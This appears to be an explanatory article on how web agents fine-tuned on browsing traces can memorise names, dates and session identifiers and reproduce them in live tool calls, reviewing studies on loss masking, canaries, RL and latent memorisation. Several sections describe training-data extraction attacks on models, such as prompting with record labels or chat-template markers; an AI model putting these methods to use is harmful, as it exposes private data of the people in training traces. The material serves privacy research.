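# Memorised browsing data in AI agents' tool calls

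## What a browsing trace contains and how models are trained on it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads what the tool returns, and either calls another tool or gives an answer. Developers often teach models to work this way by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For web agents, the examples are traces, which are full records of earlier runs, including the search queries and the addresses of the pages opened. Some of those queries and addresses contain names, travel dates or login codes. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on these traces could later include such details in a search or page request made for somebody else.

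Unlike a chatbot's reply, a tool call containing private data can go to an outside party, such as a search engine or a website, as soon as the agent's software runs it, and the user may never look at the call.

### The agent loop

Many web agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents a run of its research agent as a question q, followed by a piece of reasoning τ₀, an action α₀ and an observation o₀, then τ₁, α₁, o₁ and so on until the model writes its answer. Each action is a tool call. The model only writes the call as text, and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result, which is the observation, to the text the model reads before its next step.

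A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, called arguments. The OffSeeker agent has four tools. One searches the web and takes a query string or a list of them. Another looks up Wikipedia articles by entity name. A third takes a list of web addresses and a question, visits the pages, and returns a summary of the relevant content. The fourth runs Python code. In an example run, the agent has to work out how many cups of honey to take from a gallon before the rest weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise. Its first call sends four search queries at once, and its third call requests a textbook chapter by full address.

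The tool's format sets the structure of an argument but hardly limits its content. A query can contain any words, and an address can contain long strings that mean nothing to a human reader. The model generates both as it generates all its text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

### An example trace

The trace below is invented, as are the traveller and the hotel.

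| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Find a quiet hotel near Santa Apolónia station in Lisbon for Marta Lindqvist, 14–16 May. It must have a lift. |
| First reasoning | Search for hotels near the station that have a lift. |
| Search call | `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Marta Lindqvist quiet hotel Santa Apolónia Lisbon 14-16 May lift"}}` |
| Search result | Casa do Rio, rooms and prices: `casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon&utm_source=spring_mail&sid=8f3a91c2` |
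| Second reasoning | Casa do Rio is close to the station. Check its page for a lift. |
| Page fetch | `{"name": "visit_urls", "arguments": {"urls": ["casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon&utm_source=spring_mail&sid=8f3a91c2"], "query": "lift, quiet rooms"}}` |
| Page text | Our lift serves every floor. Courtyard rooms face away from the street. |
| Answer | Casa do Rio suits the request: it has a lift, and its courtyard rooms should be quiet. |

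The search did not need Marta's name, but agents do put such details into their queries. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read private documents and also search the open web. It includes queries in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, names the company the documents concern and describes its password policy.

Most words in Marta's query are public, since many people search for quiet hotels in Lisbon, but her name is personal data. The dates reveal nothing alone, but a stranger who sees them with her name and the city can learn when she will be away from home. Her request for a lift may also suggest an injury or a disability. A filter that checks each word separately would miss most of this information.

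The page address starts with a domain and a path, `casadorio.example/rooms`, which anyone can visit. After the question mark come the URL parameters, pairs of a name and a value:

- `city=lisbon` is public.
- `utm_source=spring_mail` is a tracking tag. It tells the hotel's analytics software that the visit came from a spring mailing. Everyone who received the mailing would share this value, so it gives away little about Marta. A sender who gave each recipient a different value would turn the tag into personal data.
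- `sid=8f3a91c2` is a session identifier, which a website gives a visitor so that it can recognise the same visitor's next request. If the site accepts the identifier from the address alone, anyone who presents it can pass for that visitor, perhaps with a booking form half filled in. It is a secret for as long as the session lasts.

Eight hexadecimal characters allow 16⁸ combinations, about 4.3 billion, so a model is very unlikely to arrive at this one by chance.

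The page text is public here because the hotel shows it to everyone, but on a page behind a login, the same field could hold the user's booking details.

### How identifying queries and addresses are

The best-known case dates from 2006, when the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users, with pseudonyms in place of user identifiers. Journalists identified one user from the content of her queries (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*).

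Their own study and another from November 2026 examine a more careful release of search data. The European Commission has ordered Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with competitors and has specified how to anonymise it first. Among other steps, Alphabet must drop any query containing a name, address or other term that fewer than 50 signed-in users searched for over 13 months. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined data anonymised this way. In six months of Irish searches, about 18% of the queries were unique. The share of unique records rose to 24% when location, device type and language were added, and to about 44% when the date was added too. In the Spanish data, they selected unique queries containing phrases such as "my name is", had a language model rank them by how rare the names were, and checked the top 100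 by hand. They identified around a dozen people. Full names had stayed in the data because the software failed to recognise them as names and then approved each word separately, which could also happen with "Marta" and "Lindqvist".

Alphabet supplied the data and paid the expenses of that study, after the Commission had rejected Alphabet's own anonymisation proposal. The dozen also come from the top of a list built to find easy cases, so 12% is not a rate for searches in general. d'Entremont and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, choosing 98,501 named people, for instance from conference and sports events, and then looking for their searches. They succeeded for 0.094%, or roughly 93 people, with Google staff verifying the matches. Each match took three hours and cost €105 on average. The team judged the risk of identification insignificant after taking into account the legal and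 organisational controls on recipients.

Marta's query is closer to the ones that Sánchez and colleagues looked for, because it includes a full name. Trace collections also do not pass through the Commission's filter, so a raw trace may well be easier to identify than either study's data. D'Entremont and colleagues also point out that the Commission's measures protect the person who searches but not the people mentioned in the query. That point applies here too, since Marta is only mentioned in the query if a colleague booked the trip.

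Web addresses can also expose private data. *The Silent Spill* (Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) collected 6.1 million addresses from security scanners, web archives and text-sharing sites, and flagged 12,331 potential exposures in the addresses or the pages behind them. Login tokens and related credentials made up 43% of these. Travel bookings were a separate category, and the exposures included 26 working password-reset links. Manual checks of about 30 items in most categories found that 10% to 15% were false alarms. Part of the collection targeted risk-prone sites, so the figures do not give a rate for the web as a whole. *Crashing Privacy* (2018) counted 21,298 session and token identifiers in a browser's leaked crash reports. Some addresses in the reports contained passwords or phone numbers. An agent that follows links across the live web is likely to pick up some strings like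 these.

### Where traces come from

Much of the published training data comes from stronger models. Zhou and colleagues generated questions about obscure people, organisations and other entities, let proprietary models answer them on the live web, and kept 33,000 traces. Five checks decided which traces survived:

- no empty or failed tool results
- correct formatting
- a length between 8,192 and 131,072 tokens
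- a correct final answer
- a general quality review by a language model, which looked for invented search results and faulty logic

None of the five checks for personal data. The traces were released openly, and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model was trained on them for three passes.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline at NVIDIA. It turned 50,000 paths through Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, into 24,000 questions. An agent tried to answer these with live web search, and about 7,000 of the resulting traces were valid. They averaged about 12 tool calls each, or some 84,000 in total. The traces keep the reasoning, the queries, the retrieved text and the supporting web addresses, and NVIDIA used them to fine-tune its Nemotron 3 Super model. The framework's documentation advises users to review or redact traces before training.

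Software wrote the questions in both collections, so they don't describe a real user's trip or illness. The traces can still contain personal data from the pages the agent reads and session identifiers from the links it follows. Obscure entities may add to this, since a little-known person's name is a rare string.

Traces of real use contain more of what users typed. The browser-agent company rtrvr, on its page *rtrvr data*, offers traces from more than 7 million production runs, including page states, the final arguments of each call, and the points where a human stepped in. Job applications make up 19% of the recent tasks it lists, and finding and contacting people another 11%. In one free sample, an online purchase, placeholders replace the delivery name, postcode and order number, but in another, the user's instruction still names the person to be messaged. The company offers to agree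 on redaction with each buyer.

Developers can also log what people type and open while doing a task in a browser. Such a log would contain their searches, along with any session identifiers in the web addresses unless someone removes them.

### The training loss and what masking removes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a trace into a long prediction exercise. The training software splits the trace into tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. For each position j it gives the model everything before that point and reads off the probability p that the model assigns to the token actually recorded there. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

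L = − Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The factor mⱼ is 1 for a token that counts towards L and 0 for one that does not. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make L smaller. No tool runs during training. The recorded tool results serve as context, as *MiroThinker* (2025) describes for its own research agent.

If each of the session identifier's eight characters is one token, and the model gives all 16 possible characters equal probability, each one adds log 16, about 2.77, to the loss, for a total of 22.2. If training raises the probability of every recorded character to 0.99, the total drops to 0.08. The formula doesn't account for meaning, so a random character in an address counts as much as the name of the tool.

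Loss masking means setting mⱼ to 0 for some tokens. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), a recipe for search agents, sets mⱼ to 1 for reasoning, tool calls and answers, and to 0 for the user's question and everything the tools return. *WebDancer* (2025) and *Davinci-Tool* (2026) also leave tool results out of the loss, and *ACC* (2026) describes this as standard for agents. *WebDancer* says the aim is to keep outside text from interfering with what the model learns about its own decisions.

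In the hotel trace, masking of this kind removes the task, the search result and the page text from the loss. But most of the sensitive strings occur twice:

| String | Where it is masked | Where the model must write it |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Lindqvist | Task | Search query |
| 14–16 May | Task | Search query |
| `utm_source=spring_mail` | Search result | Address in the page fetch |
| `sid=8f3a91c2` | Search result | Address in the page fetch |
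| "Our lift serves every floor" | Page text | Nowhere in these words |

Masking keeps the model from being trained to predict the hotel's own sentences. The model is still trained to predict the name and the session identifier, because the recorded agent copied both into arguments, which the model has to learn to write. Masking every argument would remove the examples of how to search. At least one recent recipe concentrates the loss on arguments even more. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) trains the model to predict complete tool calls and the points where its reasoning and its turn end, but only keeps the reasoning itself close to the original model's.

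Some teams don't report masking tool results out of the training loss. The loss formula that Zhou and colleagues give for OffSeeker covers the whole trace, including tool results. If their code follows the formula literally, the model was also trained to predict page text.

*ACC* points out that masked text still affects the weights indirectly, through the later tokens it helps to predict. In the example, the search result contains the full address, so it is very useful for predicting the page fetch. The model can therefore get `8f3a91c2` right either by copying it from the search result in its context or by storing it in its weights, and only storing it creates a risk for later users.

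### Memorisation, leaks and stored notes

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions of memorisation. A string is discoverably memorised if the model produces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in training. It is extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Looser definitions accept near copies. In all of these definitions, the model's weights retain a specific training string that the model can reproduce. Only an exact copy of a session identifier matters, since one wrong character makes it useless, but even a near copy of the details of Marta's trip would be harmful.

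A leak is a live tool call that contains a memorised string that the current task did not supply. For example, another user of the fine-tuned agent might ask for a Lisbon hotel in October, and the agent might search for "Marta Lindqvist quiet hotel Santa Apolónia". The search engine then receives her name without any attack. If the user had asked for a room for Marta, the same query would not be a leak, though it might still be careless. A memorised string that never appears in a live tool call is not a leak either.

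Agents can also reveal data from notes they keep about their users. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from memorisation in the weights. The notes are kept in an external store, and software inserts the relevant ones into the model's context, so they are another possible explanation when an unexpected name appears in a tool call. An operator can open the store and delete a record, whereas a string memorised in the weights has no record to delete. However, in the paper's tests, deleting only the original record left the information recoverable from summaries about 20% of the time.

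As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a web agent fine-tuned on browsing traces repeats queries or URL parameters from those traces in its live tool calls. The case for taking the risk of such leaks seriously is based on experiments with other fine-tuning data.

The closest study, *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), concerns booking assistants. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model, on a public set of 8,438 dialogues about restaurants, hotels and similar services. Before it queries its database, such a bot records what the user wants as structured text, for example the type of food, the area and the time. This record is close in form to a tool call with arguments, and the conversation serves only as context, as masked tool results do. The researchers prompted the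 model with only the label that opens such a record and kept the 100 most likely outputs. In the best setting, 67% of the individual values and 26% of the complete records matched the training data. When the prompt also contained part of a real record, the best results rose to 100% for values and over 70% for records.

These results come from a deliberate attack by someone who can see the model's token probabilities. They give the share of outputs that were correct, not the share of the training data that was extracted. Many of the values were restaurant names that recur throughout the dialogues, which are much easier to reproduce than an eight-character code that occurs in a single trace. The experiment makes it plausible that a fine-tuned model can reproduce recorded arguments, but nobody has measured how often a web agent does so in ordinary use.

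## How fine-tuning makes a model memorise tool calls

A model will usually learn to copy `sid=8f3a91c2` if the context contains it, and to recall it from its weights if not.

### How lowering the loss can store a string

Suppose the search result in Marta's trace had shown only `casadorio.example/rooms`. When the page opens, the hotel's website adds `sid=8f3a91c2` to the address, and the recording software saves this longer address as the argument of the page fetch. The model must learn to write eight characters that appear nowhere earlier in the trace.

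At the position after `sid=`, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Nothing in the context helps the model predict the recorded character, so that character's probability p starts at only about 1/16. The derivative of the loss with respect to the character's logit is p − 1, so a training step pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p, which is about 0.94 here. For a character that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99, 1 − p is only 0.01, and the step changes very little.

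The push passes back through the network to every weight that training can change. Weights that respond to the hotel's name, or to Marta's, shift so that these words make an `8` more likely after `sid=`, then an `f` after the `8`, and so on. Each time the model trains on the trace again, these probabilities rise further. Savine (2024) points out in *AI Safety* that the solution that minimises this kind of loss is, in theory, to memorise the next token for every prefix in the training data. The huge datasets used in pre-training, the general training that comes before fine-tuning, prevent most of this memorisation, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and developers often go through them several times.

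In the original trace, the search result did contain the full address. Pre-trained models are usually good at copying from their context, so p starts close to 1 and the model has little left to memorise. The training objective therefore suggests that a model will copy the values it can see and memorise the ones it can't, an inference that a recent experiment tests fairly directly.

### Tests of copying and recall

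In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) planted canaries in fine-tuning data. Canaries are made-up secrets that researchers use to test whether a model has memorised them. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to classify bank customers' queries. Some examples included an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code, which the model had to include in its answer. The query either showed the code or had the word "redacted" in its place. They computed the loss only on the answer, much as developers who mask tool results compute it only on the model's own text.

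Another experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images. The model had to type a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, which was either visible or blanked out in the screenshot. This typing action is close to a tool call with a single argument.

After training, the researchers hid the code and ranked it against other candidates by the probability the model assigned each. They report exposure, defined as log₂ N − log₂ r, where N is the number of candidates and r is the true code's rank. A code in the middle of the ranking scores 1. A code at the top scores 13.29 among the 10,000 possible bank codes, or 14.29 among the 20,000 candidates in the screenshot task.

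| Task | Median exposure, code visible in training | Median exposure, code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bank queries | below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (the maximum) by 16 appearances |
| Screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 (the maximum) at 4 appearances |

The models trained with visible codes learned to copy them. When the researchers substituted a different code, these models wrote the new one in 100% of the bank cases and 91.2% of the screenshot cases. They could barely recall the original codes, even though they had written each one dozens of times in training.

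When the screenshot displayed the code in binary, exposure lay between the other two conditions up to 16 appearances and was close to the maximum beyond that. Some tool-call arguments also need converting, for example when a task says "14 May" and the address needs `05-14`. That conversion is much easier than decoding binary, so it probably behaves more like copying.

If these results carry over to browsing traces, Marta's name is much less likely to be memorised than an identifier that the recording software added, because the task supplies her name. Partial redaction could increase the risk of memorisation. If a cleaning script removes a value from the search result but misses it in the page fetch, the model is trained to recall the value instead of copying it. Dropping old tool results to shorten a long trace could have the same effect.

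A model may memorise values even when it could copy them from the conversation. The booking assistants that Zhang and colleagues attacked leaked many values that the conversation had supplied, probably because the same restaurant names kept recurring and the model could learn which names usually fill that slot. An agent trained on hundreds of traces from one company's travel desk might learn the names of frequent travellers in the same way.

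The OpenAI tests also used the original training context with only the code missing, which a live task would rarely match so closely. Exposure only ranks a code against other candidates, so a code can come first among 20,000 without being the text the model would write, particularly when about 8.8 trillion codes are possible, as in the screenshot task.

### Repetition and timing

A model sees a string once for every copy in the data, multiplied by the number of passes over the data.

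Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in a simpler task, in which Qwen3-1.7B rewrote emails and added a code that it could not see. After the code had appeared eight times, the median exposure was 4. After 16 times, exposure reached its maximum, and the model often wrote the exact code when it chose the most likely token at each step. Xiong and colleagues cite a pre-training study with a similar result, in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on data without duplicates.

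However, there's no fixed number of repeats below which a string is safe. In the bank task, the researchers placed eight appearances of each code in the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps), median exposure rose from 3.68 to 8.74 to 13.29 the later the codes appeared. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs, median exposure fell from 8.76 to 8.16 to 1.32. Later training has less time to overwrite a code that appears late, but the model learns less from that code if the steps are smaller by then.

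A model can also memorise rare codes more strongly when its training data contains other codes that appear more often. In the screenshot task, the median exposure of codes that appeared only once rose from 4.11 to 6.99 when the researchers added other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times. For codes that appeared twice, it rose from 9.97 to the maximum. Perhaps the frequent codes train the model to associate contexts with codes in general, which helps it store the rare ones, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. If that explanation is right, a recorder that adds identifiers to every address would make each identifier easier to memorise.

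### Altered copies

Traces of similar tasks are rarely identical. A user might search for "quiet hotel Santa Apolónia lift" one day and "quiet hotel near Santa Apolónia with lift" the next. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a study from Imperial College London published in *Nature Communications*, measured how much such variants add to memorisation. The researchers inserted synthetic passages of 100 tokens, and altered copies of each, into the training data of four small open models. They then tested how well an attacker could tell from a model's probabilities which passages had been in the data. They compared the results with those for exact copies to work out how much each altered copy added to memorisation, as a fraction of what an exact copy added.

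- With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, an altered copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one, depending on the model. Two such copies therefore had more effect than one exact repeat.
- With half the tokens replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19.
- Inserting one random token after every 20 left a value of 0.83.
- Paraphrases written by other language models were worth only 0.13 to 0.34, and the ones that shared more word sequences with the original had more effect.

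The last result suggests that shared wording matters more than shared meaning. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones added only 0.11.

Altered copies are also common in practice. The researchers took passages that occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large public dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Each passage also had over 20,000 variants with up to 50 edits. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens, a common precaution, left many of these variants in place. In an article for the university, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) gives the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant variations of the same question.

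These models continued their pre-training on ordinary text, so applying the results to tool calls is an inference. What a model memorises also depends on which part of a call stays the same. The Imperial team chose the replaced tokens at random for each copy, so any given token survived in most of the lightly altered copies. Similarly, a hundred slightly different searches that all contain "Marta Lindqvist" would all help the model memorise her name. When page fetches share a template but contain different session identifiers, they mainly reinforce the template.

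### Model size and the choice of weights

Larger models memorise more of their training data, and faster, according to the research that Xiong and colleagues review. Most of that research concerns pre-training, and they list as an open question whether the same scaling holds for models fine-tuned on a specialised domain.

Developers can also choose which weights to update. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. The rank is the inner dimension shared by B and A, and a higher rank means more numbers to train.

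Savine used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short medical reports, with three passes over the data. To measure memorisation, Savine tested how well the fine-tuned model's probabilities separated training reports from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a transformer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. At rank 1, training only the value matrices gave a score of 0.80 and training only the output matrices gave 0.77, compared with 0.68 for either the query or key matrices. Scores rose with rank until about rank 50, then levelled off. Savine notes that the value and output matrices also contribute most to performance on the task, so leaving them out of training to reduce memorisation could make the model worse at it.

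LoRA by itself does not prevent memorisation. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* describes a 2026 test on pairs of names and ID numbers, with 20 passes over the data. Models trained with LoRA revealed ID numbers about as much as models trained without it. Twenty passes is a lot, so the result is weak evidence about training with a single pass. Xiong and colleagues cite a comparison in which training only the model's final output layer carried the highest risk of memorisation, probably because of overfitting.

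### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After SFT, many developers continue with reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates its own answers or tool calls, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The model no longer has to reproduce a recorded output, and a score carries far less information about any particular string than a recorded output does.

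*Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed the same data through the stages of training. The experiments mostly used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and about 6,500 synthetic Python programs. Nearly 1,500 of these programs contained a command to open a file at an invented path, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`. There were 100 different paths, and each appeared in about 15 programs. Such a path is much like an argument in a tool call because it is a structured string that names a person.

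The researchers removed examples whose answer resembled the prompt, to exclude easy guesses. They counted a program as memorised only if the model's output came within 10% of the original, measured in character edits, and if a model that had never seen the data failed to get that close.

| Use of the data | Ordinary code memorised | Outputs with the recorded file path |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
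| Training the reward model, followed by RL | 0.9% | 0% |
| Prompts during RL | under 0.5% of prompts after 70 passes | not measured |
| Direct preference training (Gemma 2B and 7B) | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model in the second row is a separate model trained on human ratings to score answers. Direct preference training, here a method called IPO, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Its high figure for ordinary code shows that a preference-learning method can memorise about as much as SFT.

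RL did not reliably erase what the model had memorised during SFT. In a separate run, the model memorised 319 ordinary programs during SFT, and 43% to 47% of them remained memorised after RL. The paper's abstract describes survival "in the majority of cases", which is slightly more than those figures support. For the file paths, the result depended on the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its state before RL. After SFT, the model produced the paths in 54.8% of outputs. After RL, the rate was still 54.8% with the strongest penalty, but it fell to 46.8% with a medium penalty and 12.6% with the weakest.

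This suggests that, for a web agent, traces used for SFT are the main concern and that a developer shouldn't count on later RL to remove a memorised address. However, the experiment involved no live tools. An agent in RL may see the same websites many times, and training can reinforce whatever it wrote in successful runs.

Models can also reproduce data from RL training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained by RL directly from a pre-trained model on public maths questions. When given only the opening of its chat format, the model produced some of the training questions word for word. The probability of many questions had risen during RL, in some cases from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised the researchers because the RL objective does not reward reproducing questions, and they did not determine how it happens.

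The maths study's finding is consistent with the low rates that Pappu and colleagues found, because their rate for RL prompts was also above zero and the maths study gives no overall rate for verbatim copies. The finding means that task descriptions used in RL need attention, as they may contain a traveller's name even when the data contains no recorded tool calls.

### Strings that seem forgotten and return

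A model that fails to reproduce a string may be able to reproduce it after further training, even if it never sees the string again. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, call this latent memorisation. They studied versions of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, saved at different points in pre-training. They chose complex strings that the model had seen only once, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and counted how many edits separated its continuation from the actual next 64 tokens.

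Some strings looked forgotten in one saved version of the model and reappeared almost exactly in a later one. To find out whether the earlier version already held them, the researchers added a little random noise to all its weights, repeated this 200 times, and kept the best continuation. This recovered strings that the model would later reproduce, but not strings it had never seen or had seen without memorising, so the matches were not due to luck. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model did not reliably recover the strings that reappeared later, but the model assigned them a clearly lower loss than other strings.

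Nobody seems to have repeated this with fine-tuned web agents. If the result holds for them, an agent that passes a memorisation test could fail the same test after its next update, even if the new data is clean.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its pre-training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 continuations for each. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's longest exact match was 26 words. Afterwards, the longest match from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, and training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had about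 the same effect. Training on synthetic stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text that resembles the pre-training data restores access to what the model had already stored.

Their headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, counts every match of five words or more across all the samples. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that researchers normally require matches of about 37 words, because short phrases can match by chance. The summaries also supply names and distinctive words, and the study did not repeat the procedure on books published too late to be in the training data. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o scored 6.3% before any fine-tuning and 19.4% after training on synthetic stories. The other two models produced exact passages of 64 and 90 words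 after the same training, which weakens the claim that synthetic text has almost no effect.

Cooper nevertheless accepts that the long passages are real and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised pre-training data. If the same holds for agents, fine-tuning on clean traces might make a model more likely to write addresses it memorised from the web during pre-training, and a second round of fine-tuning might bring back strings from the first. Both are inferences from work on books.

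### What could differ for tool calls

Most of these experiments used text longer than a typical tool-call argument. Cooper's 37-word standard makes sense for prose, where a short phrase is easy to guess. A string of eight random characters is much shorter but almost impossible to guess, whereas a model could write "quiet hotel Lisbon" without having memorised it. Short strings are also easier to reproduce without a mistake. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each token right, it writes an 8-token identifier correctly 43% of the time and a 50-token passage only 0.5% of the time.

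Rigid formats could concentrate training on the unusual parts of a call. Suppose a page fetch has 40 tokens, and the model predicts 32 of them with a probability of 0.99 because they are punctuation, parameter names or text it can copy. Those 32 tokens together add 0.32 to the loss. The other eight are identifier characters that don't appear in its context, and they add 22.2, or almost 99% of the total. Once the model has learned the format, most of the remaining training pressure is on characters it isn't meant to learn.

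Tool calls also repeat a lot. *SPECMEM* (2026), which speeds up agents by reusing past calls, describes them as highly templated and gives the example of a user who runs yesterday's query again with today's date. How this affects memorisation probably depends on where the repeats occur:

- If one identifier appears in ten calls within a trace, the model has to recall it only for the first call. After that, it can copy the value from its own earlier call.
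- If many traces contain the same value, such as the key of a shared account, the model has to recall it afresh in each trace. This is probably the most dangerous case.
- If every trace has a new identifier in an otherwise identical call, the model has little to tell it which identifier belongs where, and the training examples pull its predictions in different directions. It may learn only that some random-looking string follows `sid=` and make one up in a live call. That string would be absent from the context too, but it would not be a leak.

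## How a similar prompt brings a recorded call back

A model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, both in training and in live use. Training raised the probability of `8f3a91c2` after the text of Marta's trace up to `sid=`. Another user's agent is more likely to write the same characters the more closely the text it has just read resembles that trace.

### What a live request shares with a trace

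An agent's context has several layers, which the model reads in roughly this order:

- the chat template, a set of markers that the software puts around each message to show whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool
- the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions
- the tool definitions, which list each tool's name and arguments
- the user's task
- the run so far, including the model's reasoning, its earlier calls and the tool results

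Developers usually keep the first three layers the same in training and in use, because a model tends to work best in the format it has learned. Every live request then begins with an exact copy of text from the training data, but all the traces share this opening, so the model can't use it to choose which one to continue. Picking one trace out of 8,192 takes 13 bits of information (2¹³ = 8,192), and the shared layers provide none. A word that occurs in half the traces provides one bit, and a hotel name that occurs in only two provides 12. A model doesn't look up traces one by one, but the calculation shows why a few rare words can matter more than a long stretch of standard text.

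Suppose three other people use an agent trained on Marta's trace. One asks whether Casa do Rio in Lisbon has quiet rooms in October. Another wants a quiet hotel with a lift near Campanhã station in Porto. The third wants to compare two electric bikes.

| Layer | Same hotel | Different hotel | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, system prompt, tool definitions | Identical | Identical | Identical |
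| Task | Shares the city and "quiet" | Shares most of the wording, but not the place | Shares nothing specific |
| Search result | Casa do Rio and its address | Other hotels | Bicycle reviews |
| Start of the page fetch | `casadorio.example/rooms` | Another domain | Another domain |
| Most plausible leak | Session identifier | Marta's name in the search query | Neither |

Marta's name appears in the first search query, which the model writes after reading only the task. At that point, the Porto request matches her trace most closely. The Casa do Rio request comes closest later, when the model fetches the page and the recorded identifier follows the hotel's address.

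The outcome also depends on what the model can copy. If the new search result shows a different identifier, the model will probably use that one. If it shows only `casadorio.example/rooms`, and the training trace had no identifier to copy either, the model may write the recorded one. Marta's name is less likely to return in the Porto search, because her task supplied it.

The model's own output also adds to the match. Once it has written `casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon&utm_source=spring_mail&sid=`, the last 63 characters of its context are identical to the recording, whatever the user asked for. Only the first few tokens have to match the recording, because each match makes the next one more likely.

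This comparison is inferred from how models work, and nobody has tested it on web agents. Zhang and colleagues' attack on booking assistants is consistent with it, since the attack worked much better when the prompt included part of a real record.

### What the chat template brings back by itself

Developers usually introduce the template's markers only after pre-training, when they fine-tune the model on conversations. *Extracting alignment data in open models*, the source of the maths-question findings described earlier, tests whether these markers alone can make the model reproduce its fine-tuning data.

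The researchers used OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its training data. They gave it only a marker for the start of a document, the marker that opens the user's turn, and a line break, so the model generated both a user's question and an answer. They collected a million such outputs at a temperature of 1. They then used an embedding model to convert each output, and each of the 939,000 examples in the SFT data, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their lists, which is close to 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing. For every output, the researchers found the most similar training example and counted a score above 0.95 as memorisation, a threshold they chose by inspecting samples.

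The researchers also tried string matching on 100,000 outputs. One score they used is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other and n is the length of the longer text. With a threshold of 0.9, which Google had used for its Gemini 2.5 models, almost no outputs counted as memorised. The researchers conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by a factor of ten.

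In one pair of texts, the output and the training example pose the same arithmetic problem, with the same answer and almost the same working, but four of the five multiple-choice options contain different numbers. The pair has an embedding score of 0.986 but a string score of only 0.699. Long outputs also tend to get low string scores because they offer more places for small differences.

A high embedding score doesn't prove that the model stored that example. A model that has learned a common type of maths problem could write a new one that resembles many training examples. The outputs were still useful as training data. A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 filtered outputs performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, but was clearly worse at following instructions.

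The template had a modest effect. In a comparison of 1,000 outputs per prompt, the average best-match score was 0.892 with the template's opening and 0.857 with only the marker for a new document. Some examples came back much more readily than others, especially those with many variants in the data or with similar texts in earlier training.

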